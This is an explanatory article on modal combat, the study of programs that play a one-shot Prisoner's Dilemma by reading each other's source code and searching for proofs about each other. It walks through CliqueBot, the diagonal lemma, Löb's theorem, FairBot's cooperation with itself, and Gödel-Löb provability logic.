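# Modal combat: cooperation between programs that read and prove things about each other

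## The Prisoner's Dilemma between programs that can read each other

Modal combat is a topic in game theory and mathematical logic. It concerns computer programs that play a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each program can read the other's source code and search for mathematical proofs about what the other will do. ("Modal" refers to modal logic, originally the logic of necessity and possibility, which logicians also use to reason about provability.) The Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard example of a game in which self-interest leaves both players worse off, and the textbook advice for a single round between strangers is to defect. Programs that can read each other can avoid this outcome by making their moves depend on each other's. This dependence is circular, and most of the theory deals with how to resolve the circularity.

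### The game, and the case for defecting

Two players each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D) without first seeing the other's choice. The payoffs here are 5, 3, 1 and 0, which *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) treats as the traditional set. The first number in each cell is the first player's payoff.

| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
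|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| First player defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the second player cooperates, the first player earns 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If the second player defects, the first player earns 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting earns more whatever the second player does, so game theorists say that defection strictly dominates cooperation. The payoffs are symmetric, so the same reasoning applies to the second player. Both therefore defect and earn 1 each, although they would have earned 3 each if both had cooperated.

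Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, gave two further arguments for defecting, though he thought dominance the most powerful. The first is that mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing alone. The second is that a defector is sure of at least 1, while a cooperator may end up with nothing. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, states that the payoff table must already include everything the players care about. If defecting damages a player's reputation, the payoffs must reflect that harm, and the game may then no longer be a Prisoner's Dilemma.

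Some theorists have never been content with this. Anatol Rapoport argued in 1966 that two perfectly rational players in the same position must decide alike. The only possible outcomes would then be 3 each and 1 each, so both should cooperate. Douglas Hofstadter revived the argument in 1983 and called it superrationality, but most players in a tournament he ran defected. The economist Ken Binmore suggested in the 1980s that players might exchange complete descriptions of themselves, as code numbers, before play. He still considered cooperation in this game irrational, and held that a rational player should be able to exploit an opponent's bad play. R. Preston McAfee, in an unpublished article of 1984, and Howard, who learned of that article only as his own paper went to press, each constructed a program that cooperates with exact copies of itself. Tennenholtz reached the same program through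 a new equilibrium concept in *Program Equilibrium* (2004). Vladimir Slepnev showed in an unpublished draft of 2012 that two programs can cooperate by finding proofs about each other. Participants in a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley in April 2013 built a general theory around his result, and Barasz, Christiano and colleagues presented the theory in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014).

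### Handing in a program instead of a move

In the program version of the game, each player writes and submits a program instead of choosing C or D directly. Each program takes the other's text as input and outputs C or D, and the players receive payoffs from the same table. X(Y) denotes the move that program X makes when its input is the text of program Y. If one player submits X and the other submits Y, the moves are X(Y) and Y(X).

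Choosing a program is itself a choice in a game, only with a far longer list of options than C and D. A program equilibrium, Tennenholtz's concept, is a Nash equilibrium of this larger game: a pair of programs such that neither player gains by handing in a different one. For the first player, whose payoff is u₁, the condition is that for every alternative program X′

u₁( X(Y), Y(X) ) ≥ u₁( X′(Y), Y(X′) ),

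and the same must hold for the second player. The replacement X′ appears twice on the right-hand side. In the ordinary game a player who switches from C to D leaves the opponent's move where it was, and the dominance argument relies on exactly that. Here the switch also changes what the opponent reads, and the opponent's move may change with it.

The definition assumes that every program finishes and outputs a move. Tennenholtz ensured this by using a small programming language without loops and heavily penalizing any player who submits a faulty program. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) restricts the game to a set of programs that always finish when run on one another's code. Tennenholtz traced the idea behind the game to John von Neumann, who pointed out in the 1940s that a program is both a set of instructions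 and a file that other programs, or the program itself, can read and compare.

The two simplest programs ignore their input. CooperateBot always cooperates and DefectBot always defects. A pair of CooperateBots is not an equilibrium, because either player could submit DefectBot instead and earn 5. A pair of DefectBots is still an equilibrium, because no program earns more than 1 against DefectBot. Duclaux and colleagues prove more generally that for any equilibrium in definite moves, the programs that always make those moves are also in equilibrium. Letting programs read each other can therefore add better outcomes, but it doesn't remove any of the bad ones.

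Barasz and colleagues call a program X *unexploitable* if there is no program Y for which X(Y) = C and Y(X) = D. An unexploitable program never gets the payoff of 0 in the table. DefectBot is trivially unexploitable because it never cooperates, while CooperateBot is exploitable because it cooperates even with DefectBot. It is harder to write an unexploitable program that still cooperates with a wide range of opponents.

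### CliqueBot

McAfee, Howard and Tennenholtz each found the program now called CliqueBot. It cooperates if the opponent's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise.

To apply the rule, the program needs access to its own text, but a program that contained a full copy of itself would also have to contain a copy of that copy, and so on. Howard avoided this with a technique programmers call quining, which works even in plain English. The algorithm consists of some instructions followed by the same instructions in quotation marks. A reader following the instructions checks that the opponent's text begins with the quoted passage and that the rest is the same passage in quotation marks, so one stored copy is enough to check both halves. Howard also wrote the algorithm in the programming language BASIC, as eighteen lines of instructions, eighteen lines of data that repeat them, and an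 END line.

If both players submit CliqueBot, the texts match, both programs cooperate, and each player earns 3. If one player submits a different program, the texts differ and the other player's CliqueBot defects, so the player who switched earns 1 by defecting or 0 by cooperating. Neither player can gain by switching, so the pair is a program equilibrium, and it achieves mutual cooperation in a single round without a contract. CliqueBot is also unexploitable, because it cooperates only with copies of itself, which cooperate back.

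Howard imagined a tournament between five copies of this program, which he called MIRROR, and five programs that always defect, with each program playing every other once. He gave each player 2 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, so each defector finishes with 9 points and each MIRROR with 13. With the payoffs in the table above, each defector would still get 9, but each MIRROR would get 17.

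Howard considered the objection that two copies of one program are really a single player, so that no game takes place. He replied that two programs could compare only the subroutines they use for the Prisoner's Dilemma and differ in everything else. He also described a pair of programs, P and Q, that recognise each other although neither recognises its own copy. His answer seems sound, but in both cases cooperation still depends on the exact text of a program or subroutine.

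Tennenholtz generalised the construction. Programs that compare texts and punish any deviator can support every outcome that the players can reach by randomising their moves independently, provided that each player gets at least the payoff the other could hold it down to, which is 1 in this game. These outcomes can be unequal. If the first player always cooperates and the second cooperates half the time, the first earns 1.5 on average and the second earns 4, and some pair of programs supports this outcome in equilibrium. Equilibrium alone therefore does not select mutual cooperation, and a theory that relies on equilibrium must also address which programs people would have reason to write.

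### One changed comment

Critch points out that adding a comment to one of the two programs is enough to break the CliqueBot equilibrium. The computer skips comments when it runs the code, so the program behaves exactly as before, but the two texts no longer match. Both CliqueBots therefore defect, and each player earns 1. The same happens if one player writes in C++ and the other in Python. Howard had also noticed that a few extra spaces in one line of his BASIC program, and in the matching line of data, produce a new type that cooperates with its own kind and defects against the original. Barasz and colleagues give a mathematical version of the problem, in which two CliqueBots use different schemes to encode formulas as numbers.

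The inventors' own programs would have defected against each other, as LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues note in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*. Both men had the same rule and purpose in mind, but Howard wrote his version in BASIC and McAfee specified his as a formula in the theory of computable functions.

Giving a CliqueBot a list of acceptable opponents would leave most of the problem unsolved, because each programmer would still have to anticipate the other's program before the game begins. The general theorem in *Program Equilibrium* extends beyond the Prisoner's Dilemma but has the same weakness, since it also relies on comparing programs' texts. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* calls the resulting equilibria "very brittle". A better program would consider what its opponent's code does rather than exactly how it is written.

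### Running the opponent's code

The obvious way to find out what a program does is to run it. Consider a program that runs its opponent, giving it the program's own source code as input, and then copies the opponent's move. It cooperates with CooperateBot, which returns C, and defects against DefectBot, which returns D. Differences in comments and spacing no longer matter, and the program seems impossible to exploit.

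Suppose two such programs, A and B, play each other. To choose its move, A has to compute B(A), so it runs B on the text of A. But B's first step is to compute A(B), so the simulated B runs A on the text of B, and this second A runs another B. Each call waits for the result of the next, and none ever returns. Neither program outputs a move, so neither player has a payoff.

A time limit ends the regress without producing cooperation. Howard considered a program that simulates its opponent for N steps, copies the opponent's move if the simulation has finished by then, and otherwise defects. Two copies with the same N defect against each other. For suppose a copy could finish within N steps. Its opponent, being identical, takes just as long, so the copy would have to simulate that whole run to the end and then still make its own move, all in the time that the run itself takes. It can't, so each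 simulation hits the limit and each copy defects. (Simulations that do terminate in cooperation exist, but they need a further ingredient, which a later section introduces.)

### The circle

Simulation gets stuck because the rule "I cooperate if and only if you cooperate" does not determine what two programs that follow it will do. Let p stand for "the first program cooperates" and q for "the second program cooperates". If the first program follows the rule, p and q are either both true or both false, which logicians write as p ↔ q. If the second program follows it, then q ↔ p, which is the same condition. The two programs have therefore placed only one constraint on two unknowns, and it is satisfied whether both cooperate or both defect.

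Other rules allow no consistent outcome. Suppose a program with the rule "I cooperate if and only if you defect" plays its own copy. The two programs have the same text and receive the same input, so they must make the same move. But the rule requires each to make the opposite move from the other, so neither C nor D satisfies it. The table lists some pairings, with ¬ for "not".

| First program's rule | Second program's rule | Conditions | Consistent outcomes |
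|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate iff you do | Always defect | p ↔ q, q false | both defect |
| Cooperate iff you do | Cooperate iff you do | p ↔ q | both cooperate; both defect |
| Cooperate iff you do | Cooperate iff you defect | p ↔ q, q ↔ ¬p | none |
| Cooperate iff you defect | An exact copy | p ↔ ¬q, p ↔ q | none |

Only the first line determines the outcome. An assignment of moves that satisfies every rule is a *fixed point* of the rules. In *Program equilibrium*, van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011) look for fixed points directly. Barasz and colleagues object that many interesting cases have several fixed points or none, so this approach does not yield an algorithm that a player could submit. They want a form of conditional cooperation for which every pairing has exactly one consistent outcome, preferably with two conditional cooperators getting 3 each.

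### Proofs, Peano Arithmetic and code numbers

Their solution is to have the program check whether there is a *proof* that the opponent cooperates, rather than whether the opponent cooperates.

A formal proof is a finite list of lines, each a string of symbols. Every line either is an axiom, which the system takes as a starting point, or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. The usual rule derives "Q" from "P" and "if P then Q". The last line is the sentence that the list proves. Checking a proof requires no understanding, so a computer can do it. A computer can also search for proofs by generating every possible list of lines in order of length and checking each one.

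Peano Arithmetic (PA) is a formal system of this kind for the whole numbers 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. Its axioms describe the step from each number to the next, addition and multiplication. They also include the principle of induction: if 0 has a property, and the number after any number with the property also has it, then all numbers have it. The theory of modal combat assumes that PA is *sound*, meaning that everything it proves is true, and few mathematicians would dispute this.

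PA's sentences are only about numbers, but PA can be used to reason about programs because Kurt Gödel showed how to encode strings of symbols as numbers. For example, if 1 stands for "0", 2 for "=" and 3 for "S" (the sign for "the next number after"), then the sentence "0 = 0" has the code number 121, and "S0 = S0" has 31231. A real scheme has more symbols and needs more digits for each. Proofs and the source code of programs are also strings of symbols, so they have code numbers too, and checking a proof becomes a calculation with numbers. PA can express "The number m encodes a proof of the sentence with code number n" because this is a statement of arithmetic, like "m is divisible by n", though a much longer one.

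For any sentence P, the notation □P, read "box P", abbreviates the arithmetical sentence "there is a number that encodes a proof of P in PA". The statement "program X outputs C when its input is Y" can also be written in arithmetic, as a claim about two code numbers and a computation. Barasz and colleagues treat the players as formulas of arithmetic with one gap in them. The opponent's code number fills the gap, and the player cooperates if the resulting sentence is true and defects if it is false. They do this partly for convenience, because a search for a proof that doesn't exist would go on forever without a limit, whereas a formula is simply true or false. The versions with a limited search are closer to real programs but harder to analyse.

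Proving and simulating are closely related, as Duclaux and colleagues observe, since a completed simulation is a kind of proof of what the program does. But a proof need not retrace a program's steps. It can use general facts about the code, just as a mathematician can show that a sum of a billion terms is even without adding them up. This is why a search for proofs may succeed even when mutual simulation never ends.

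The new rule changes the first program's condition from p ↔ q to p ↔ □q, which means that the program cooperates if and only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates. This program is called FairBot. If PA is sound, FairBot is unexploitable, because it cooperates only when its opponent provably, and therefore actually, cooperates. It is harder to see what two FairBots do when they play each other, since each appears unable to cooperate until the other provably does. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists this question without giving them hints, and by his account all of them got it wrong at first, as he had himself.

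## How self-reference and Löb's theorem make FairBot cooperate with itself

Two FairBots cooperate with each other. The proof takes a couple of lines, but it relies on a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, and Löb's proof of that theorem uses a sentence of arithmetic that refers to itself. FairBot needs self-reference too, because it searches for proofs about what its opponent does after reading FairBot's own text.

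### Programs that use their own text

A quine is a program that prints its own source code. The University of Waterloo's *Recursion Theorem* gives this example in the language Python:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a template under the name s. The second line prints the template, replacing %r with a quoted copy of the template. This reproduces the program's first line. The rest of the template is a line break, written \n, and the text of the second line, in which the doubled percent sign prints as a single one. The template never has to contain itself, because the program uses it both as the text to print and as the text to insert, much as Howard's algorithm used one stored passage for two purposes.

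A program can do other things with its text besides printing it. Stephen Kleene proved a general result in 1938, now called the recursion theorem, which Keller (2010), in *The Recursion Theorem*, summarises informally: a program can have access to its own code. More exactly, take any program F with two inputs, the first of which is a program's text. Then there is a program N with one input such that, for every x,

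N(x) = F(N, x).

Given x, N does whatever F would do if given the text of N and x. If F ignores x and prints its first input, N is a quine. Moschovakis uses this method in *Kleene's amazing second recursion theorem* to obtain a Turing machine (a simple mathematical model of a computer) that starts on a blank tape, prints its own description and stops. If F returns C when its two inputs are identical and D otherwise, N is CliqueBot.

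N can be built in three steps.

1. For any two-input program R, let self(R) be the text of a one-input program that, given x, runs R on the pair (R, x). Writing this text is mechanical. It consists of a stored copy of R and an instruction to run R with that copy as its first input.
2. Let Q be a two-input program that, given the pair (R, x), works out the text self(R) and then runs F on the pair (self(R), x).
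3. Let N be self(Q).

N is self(Q), so given x, it runs Q on the pair (Q, x). Q then computes self(Q), which is N, and runs F on the pair (N, x). The result is F(N, x).

### Sentences that refer to their own code number

The diagonal lemma does for sentences of arithmetic what the recursion theorem does for programs. Let φ(x) be any formula with one gap, x, such as "x is even" or "the sentence with code number x has no proof". The lemma states that there is a sentence ψ for which

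PA proves ψ ↔ φ(⌜ψ⌝),

where ⌜ψ⌝ stands for the code number of ψ. In effect, ψ is a sentence meaning "my code number has the property φ".

Logicians often find the proof of the diagonal lemma baffling. *Proof of the Diagonal Lemma in Logic* (2020) quotes György Serény, who considers the usual textbook version "not self-evident to say the least", and Wayne Wasserman, who compares it to pulling a rabbit out of a hat. The proof is easier to follow after seeing the proof of the recursion theorem, because both take the same three steps.

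The first step is to put a formula's own code number into its gap. The simple code used earlier wrote 1 for "0", 2 for "=" and 3 for "S". If we also write 4 for the gap x, the formula "x = 0" has the code number 421. PA writes the number 421 as 421 copies of S followed by 0, so filling the gap with 421 gives the sentence "SS…S0 = 0". This sentence's own code number is 421 threes followed by 121. The sentence is false, but that doesn't matter here. If n is the code number of a formula with one gap, let e(n) be the code number of the sentence that results from putting n into that gap, so that e(421) is 33…3121. *The Diagonalization Lemma*, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, stresses that such substitution is purely mechanical, both for formulas and for their code numbers. PA can therefore express e and prove what its values are.

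For the second step, let β(x) be the formula φ(e(x)), and let b be its code number. For the third step, let ψ be the sentence β(b).

The sentence ψ is equivalent to φ(e(b)) by the definition of β. The number e(b) is the code number of the sentence formed by putting b into the gap of β. That sentence is β(b), which is ψ, so e(b) is ⌜ψ⌝. PA can carry out this calculation, so it proves that ψ is equivalent to φ(⌜ψ⌝). Critch uses the same self-substitution to prove a version of the lemma that also allows parameters, such as a limit on proof length.

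ψ does not contain its own code number written out, which would be impossible for the same reason that a program cannot contain a full copy of itself. It contains a recipe for a calculation, and the result of the calculation is the code number of ψ.

### Gödel's, Henkin's and Löb's sentences

Different choices of φ give different self-referential sentences. Three of them lead up to Löb's theorem.

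| Sentence | What PA proves about it | Informal reading |
|---|---|---|
| Gödel's G | G ↔ ¬□G | "I am not provable" |
| Henkin's H | H ↔ □H | "I am provable" |
| Löb's L | L ↔ (□L → P) | "If I am provable, then P" |

Suppose PA proved G. PA could then verify that proof and so prove □G. But it could also derive ¬□G from G, which would be a contradiction. So if PA is consistent, G has no proof in PA. Since G is equivalent to the statement that it has no such proof, G is true but unprovable in PA. This is the core of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem.

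In 1952, Leon Henkin asked whether PA proves the opposite sentence, H, which is true if and only if PA proves it. Neither answer leads to an obvious contradiction, since H could be provable and true or unprovable and false. Similarly, two players can satisfy the rule "I cooperate if and only if you cooperate" by both cooperating or both defecting. *Provability Logic*, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, recounts that Löb settled Henkin's question three years later with a more general theorem, which implies that PA proves H.

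Löb's proof uses the sentence L, in which P can be any sentence. The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* introduces the proof through a fallacious argument that Santa Claus exists, an instance of Curry's paradox. Let S be the sentence "if S is true, then Santa Claus exists". Assume that S is true. Then the conditional and its first half both hold, so Santa Claus exists. This shows that if S is true, then Santa Claus exists. That conditional is S itself, so S is true, and therefore Santa Claus exists.

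The paradox doesn't arise in arithmetic, because no formula of PA expresses "x is the code number of a true sentence". PA does have a formula for "x is the code number of a provable sentence". Replacing "true" with "provable" turns the argument into a valid proof with one extra assumption, which is needed to get from "the sentence is provable" to the sentence itself.

### Three rules that provability obeys

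The proof uses three facts about □, which hold for all sentences A and B.

1. If PA proves A, then PA proves □A.
2. PA proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
3. PA proves □A → □□A.

Rule 1 holds because checking a proof is a finite calculation with numbers, and PA can prove the result of any such calculation. If the number m encodes a proof of A, PA can prove that it does, and hence that some number does. Rule 2 holds because a proof of "if A then B" followed by a proof of A becomes a proof of B when B is added as the last line, and PA can prove that this always works.

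Rule 3 comes from carrying out the argument for rule 1 inside PA. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* estimates that the details take about a dozen pages and leaves them to a standard monograph by George Boolos. David Hilbert and Paul Bernays used more complicated conditions in 1939, which Löb later simplified into these three.

Rule 1 applies only when there is a proof of A. It does not imply that PA proves A → □A for every A, and a sound theory could not, because some instances are false. For example, Gödel's sentence G is true and □G is false, so G → □G is false.

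### Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem states that, for any sentence P, if PA proves □P → P, then PA proves P.

To prove Löb's theorem, we assume that PA proves □P → P and use the diagonal lemma to obtain the sentence L. PA proves every formula in the table.

| Line | PA proves | Reason | In plain words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | L ↔ (□L → P) | Diagonal lemma | L is equivalent to "if L is provable, then P". |
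| 2 | L → (□L → P) | Half of line 1 | If L holds, so does that conditional. |
| 3 | □(L → (□L → P)) | Rule 1 on line 2 | Line 2 has a proof, and PA can verify this. |
| 4 | □L → □(□L → P) | Rule 2 on line 3 | If L is provable, then "if L is provable, then P" is provable too. |
| 5 | □L → (□□L → □P) | Rule 2 on line 4 | If L is provable, and it is also provable that L is provable, then P is provable. |
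| 6 | □L → □□L | Rule 3 | If L is provable, then it is provable that L is provable. |
| 7 | □L → □P | Lines 5 and 6 | So if L is provable, P is provable. |
| 8 | □P → P | The assumption | If P is provable, then P. |
| 9 | □L → P | Lines 7 and 8 | So if L is provable, then P. |
| 10 | L | Lines 1 and 9 | Line 9 is the conditional that L is equivalent to, so L follows. |
| 11 | □L | Rule 1 on line 10 | L now has a proof, and PA can verify this. |
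| 12 | P | Lines 9 and 11 | L is provable, so P follows. |

Lines 1 to 7 hold for every sentence P. The proof uses the assumption only at line 8, to replace "P is provable" with "P". Löb's theorem also answers Henkin's question. PA proves H ↔ □H, so it proves □H → H, and therefore it proves H.

By Löb's theorem, PA proves □P → P ("if PA proves P, then P") only when it proves P itself, and the conditional then follows trivially from P. This is surprising because anyone who believes that PA proves only true sentences accepts □P → P for every P, and might expect PA to prove all of these conditionals.

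Critch illustrates this with the Riemann Hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Suppose the hypothesis is false. It still seems safe to claim that if PA proves the hypothesis, then the hypothesis is true. But if PA could prove this claim, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove the hypothesis. If PA is sound, it proves nothing false, so it cannot prove the claim.

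Another instance concerns ⊥, the sentence that is always false. The formula □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to ¬□⊥, which expresses that PA is consistent. If PA proved its own consistency, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove ⊥ and be inconsistent. So if PA is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Adding the consistency of PA as a new axiom gives the system PA+1, but by the same argument, PA+1 cannot prove its own consistency either.

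### FairBot's definition

Barasz and colleagues trace FairBot to a 2010 post on the discussion site LessWrong by a contributor with the username cousin_it, whose version searched only for proofs up to some large fixed length. In pseudocode, the version without a limit is:

```
FairBot(X):
    if PA proves "X(FairBot) = C":
        return C
    else:
        return D
```

The name FairBot occurs inside the program, in the sentence that it tries to prove. For a program, the recursion theorem supplies the text that belongs there. For a formula of arithmetic, the diagonal lemma supplies the code number. Barasz and colleagues write the definition as a formula, with FB for FairBot:

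[FB(X) = C] ↔ □[X(FB) = C].

PA itself can prove this equivalence for each opponent X, because it only restates how the program works. Both proofs of cooperation depend on this.

### Why two FairBots cooperate

Let p be the sentence "FB(FB) = C", meaning that FairBot cooperates when its opponent is FairBot. Substituting FB for X in the definition gives p ↔ □p. PA proves this equivalence, so it proves □p → p, and by Löb's theorem it proves p.

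The sentence p is thus a Henkin sentence about a game. PA proves p, so FairBot's search finds a proof and FairBot cooperates. This last step does not assume that PA is sound, because FairBot cooperates whenever a proof exists.

Critch says people usually expect defection because neither program is told to take a leap of faith, so both proof searches must continue until they reach their limits. Some of the people he asked predicted cooperation, but for invalid reasons, such as that cooperating would be better for the programs.

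The usual reasoning wrongly assumes that a proof of cooperation has to follow the opponent's search to its end, though it would be correct for programs that simulate each other. Löb's proof, with "FB(FB) = C" as P, is a proof of the kind that FairBot needs, and none of its twelve lines traces a search. The sentence L becomes "if this sentence is provable, then FairBot cooperates with FairBot". Line 8, which says that FairBot cooperates if a proof of cooperation exists, comes from reading the code, and the remaining lines follow from the three rules.

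Both players submit the same program in this argument, so there is only one move to work out. FairBot, unlike CliqueBot, can also cooperate with a program that isn't a copy of itself. Barasz and colleagues show this with a second proof, for two separately written programs FB₁ and FB₂. Let A be the sentence that FB₁ cooperates with FB₂, and let B be the sentence that FB₂ cooperates with FB₁. FB₁ cooperates if it finds a proof of B, and FB₂ cooperates if it finds a proof of A. PA can establish both facts from the code, so it proves the following:

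1. □B → A and □A → B. Each program cooperates if there is a proof that the other does.
2. (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B), where ∧ means "and". If each program's cooperation is provable, both programs cooperate. This combines the two halves of line 1.
3. □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B). If it is provable that both cooperate, then each one's cooperation is provable separately.
4. □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B). This follows from lines 2 and 3.
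5. A ∧ B. This follows from line 4 by Löb's theorem.

Barasz and colleagues mark line 3 as a tautology, but it depends on the rules for □. PA proves that A ∧ B implies A. By rule 1, PA also proves that this implication is provable, and rule 2 then gives □(A ∧ B) → □A. The same reasoning works for B.

The second proof doesn't require the programs to have the same text or make the same move. It also uses only half of FairBot's definition, that FairBot cooperates if there is a proof that its opponent cooperates. So FairBot cooperates with any program that PA can prove meets this same condition, including programs that also cooperate in other cases.

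### Why they don't both defect

Mutual defection can still look just as consistent. Suppose neither FairBot cooperates and PA doesn't prove that either one does. Each program then searches for a proof, finds none and defects, as its rule requires. Both sides of p ↔ □p are false, so the equivalence holds.

With the earlier rule, p ↔ q, nothing except the rule itself constrained the two moves, so both outcomes really were possible. In p ↔ □p, the right-hand side is a claim about what follows from PA's axioms, and those axioms leave no choice about whether a proof exists. Löb's theorem shows that one does. The supposition that PA proves neither one's cooperation is simply false. (A more general theorem shows that whenever every reference to the players' moves lies inside a box, the equations have only one solution.)

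The same argument can't be run in reverse to prove that FairBot defects against itself, because PA cannot prove its own consistency. The reverse argument needs PA to prove □¬p → ¬p, meaning that if there is a proof that FairBot defects against itself, then it defects. The natural way to argue for this is that if PA proves that FairBot defects, PA does not also prove that it cooperates, so FairBot's search for a proof of cooperation fails and it defects. The first step assumes that PA is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a sentence and its negation. Barasz and colleagues call PA's inability to prove this a "subtle but essential feature of mathematical logic".

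The argument for cooperation needs no such assumption. FairBot cooperates if a proof of cooperation exists, whatever else PA might prove. It defects only if no proof of cooperation exists, and PA cannot infer that from a proof of defection. Barasz and colleagues attribute this asymmetry to FairBot's "positive criterion for action".

Reversing FairBot's rule reverses the outcome. Suppose a program cooperates unless PA proves that its opponent defects. Against a copy of itself, it defects if and only if PA proves that it defects. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that it defects, so both copies defect. In both cases, the copies make whichever move they are programmed to make on finding a proof that the opponent makes the same move. FairBot gets 3 points against itself because its author chose C as that move.

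### What makes FairBot unexploitable

FairBot cooperates only if it proves that its opponent cooperates, so it is unexploitable if PA is sound. A pair of FairBots is therefore a program equilibrium. A player could improve on the payoff of 3 from mutual cooperation only by getting 5, which would require the other player's FairBot to cooperate with a program that defects against it.

The soundness of PA is essential here. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove every sentence, including the sentence that DefectBot cooperates. FairBot would find that proof and cooperate with DefectBot, so it would behave exactly like CooperateBot.

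If the opponent is a program that finishes and outputs a move, PA's consistency is enough to ensure that FairBot won't cooperate with it when it defects. PA can prove that such a program defects by tracing its run, so if PA also proved that it cooperates, PA would be inconsistent. When the players are formulas of arithmetic, there may be no finite run to trace, and a consistent system can prove something false about what a formula does. An argument that covers every such opponent therefore has to assume that PA is sound.

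### Different languages and different proof systems

FairBot does not share CliqueBot's brittleness, because it never compares texts. In the second proof, the text of each program matters only at line 1, where PA must prove that the program cooperates if it finds a proof that the other cooperates. Adding a comment, renaming variables, or translating the program from C++ to Python doesn't affect this. Two FairBots can also use different schemes for encoding formulas as numbers, if PA can prove that the schemes agree on which sentences are provable.

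A programmer could, however, write a program that behaves like FairBot but whose code is so contorted that PA cannot prove that it does. The proof would then fail because line 1 would be missing. FairBot and CliqueBot also defect against each other. CliqueBot defects because their texts differ, so FairBot finds no proof that CliqueBot cooperates and defects as well.

Barasz and colleagues show that two FairBots can cooperate even if they search for proofs in different formal systems. This works if there is a system S for which Löb's theorem holds, both FairBots' systems prove everything S proves, and S can prove that they do. Suppose S proves that both FairBots cooperate. Then each FairBot's system proves that the other cooperates, so both cooperate. S can carry out this reasoning, so it proves that if S proves that both cooperate, then both cooperate. By Löb's theorem, S therefore proves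 that both cooperate. The FairBots' own systems prove this too, so each FairBot finds the proof it is looking for.

The two systems may even contradict each other. In an example from Barasz and colleagues, one FairBot searches for proofs in PA+1, which adds to PA the axiom that PA is consistent. The other uses PA+¬Con(PA), which adds the axiom that PA is inconsistent. If PA is sound, that second axiom is false, but the system containing it is still consistent. If adding the axiom to PA led to a contradiction, PA would prove the axiom's negation, and hence its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out. Both systems include all of PA's axioms, so PA can serve as the shared system S. The proof that both FairBots cooperate uses only PA, so the disagreement about PA's consistency doesn't affect it.

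However, the FairBot with the false axiom can be exploited. Let Y be a player, written as a formula of arithmetic, that cooperates if and only if PA proves that 0 = 1. PA does not prove this, so Y defects against everyone. But PA+¬Con(PA) proves that PA is inconsistent, and therefore that PA proves everything, including 0 = 1, so it proves that Y cooperates. The FairBot that uses PA+¬Con(PA) then cooperates with Y and gets 0, while Y gets 5. A FairBot that uses PA or PA+1 finds no proof that Y cooperates, so it defects.

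## Computing what two modal agents do to each other

The two proofs that FairBots cooperate depend on finding the right steps, and a different pair of programs would need its own proof. Running the programs doesn't help, because an unlimited search for a proof never ends if no proof exists. Arbital's *Modal combat*, an article in an online encyclopedia, therefore supposes that the players have a halting oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether a given computation ever stops. There is also no general mechanical test for whether PA proves a given sentence. But for a large family of programs, including FairBot, anyone can work out the result of a match on paper by filling in a small table of truth values.

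### Gödel-Löb logic

The table comes from GL, or Gödel-Löb logic, which keeps the box and discards the rest of arithmetic. Its formulas consist of letters such as p and q, the constants ⊤ (always true) and ⊥ (always false), the usual connectives ¬, ∧, ∨, → and ↔, and □. It has no numbers and no way to say "for every number". Its axioms are all formulas of the following kinds:

1. tautologies, such as A ∨ ¬A;
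2. □(A → B) → (□A → □B);
3. □(□A → A) → □A.

GL also has two rules of inference. One derives B from A and A → B, and the other derives □A from A.

Axiom 2 and the second rule of inference are two of the three facts about provability used in Löb's proof, and axiom 3 is Löb's theorem written as a single formula. The remaining fact, □A → □□A, follows from these axioms, so GL doesn't need it as a separate axiom.

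The letters stand for sentences of arithmetic. If GL proves a formula, then PA proves every sentence that results from replacing the letters with sentences of arithmetic and reading □ as "PA proves". Barasz and colleagues can therefore treat p and q as the moves of two programs, calculate in GL, and obtain a theorem of PA about those programs. Robert Solovay proved the converse in 1976: if GL does not prove a formula, then for some choice of sentences PA does not prove the result. So GL contains every general law of provability that PA can establish.

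Unlike PA, GL is decidable, meaning that a mechanical procedure can always determine whether it proves a given formula. But GL has no quantifiers ("for all" and "there is"), as Arbital points out. A programmer might want an agent that cooperates only with opponents it can prove unexploitable, but no formula of GL can express "unexploitable" because it is a claim about all possible programs. Barasz and colleagues list the study of such agents as an open problem.

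### Modal agents and their rank

A formula is *fully modalized* if every letter in it is inside a box. The formulas □p, ¬□p and □(p → □q) are fully modalized, and so is ⊤, which has no letters. The formula p ∧ □q is not, because p is outside the box.

A modal agent is a program whose move depends on a fully modalized formula about its opponent's moves. It can therefore respond to what is provable about the opponent, but not directly to what the opponent does. In the definition given by Barasz and colleagues, X is a modal agent of rank k if there are a fully modalized formula φ and modal agents Y₁, …, Yₙ, all of rank lower than k, such that for every opponent Z, PA proves

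[X(Z) = C] ↔ φ( [Z(X) = C], [Z(Y₁) = C], …, [Z(Yₙ) = C] ).

The first slot of φ is about how Z treats X itself, and the others are about how Z treats fixed, simpler programs. An agent of rank 0 has only the first slot. In the table below, p means the opponent cooperates with the agent, and q means the opponent cooperates with DefectBot.

| Agent | Cooperates if and only if | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | ⊤ | 0 |
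| DefectBot | ⊥ | 0 |
| FairBot | □p | 0 |
| PrudentBot | □p ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬q) | 1 |

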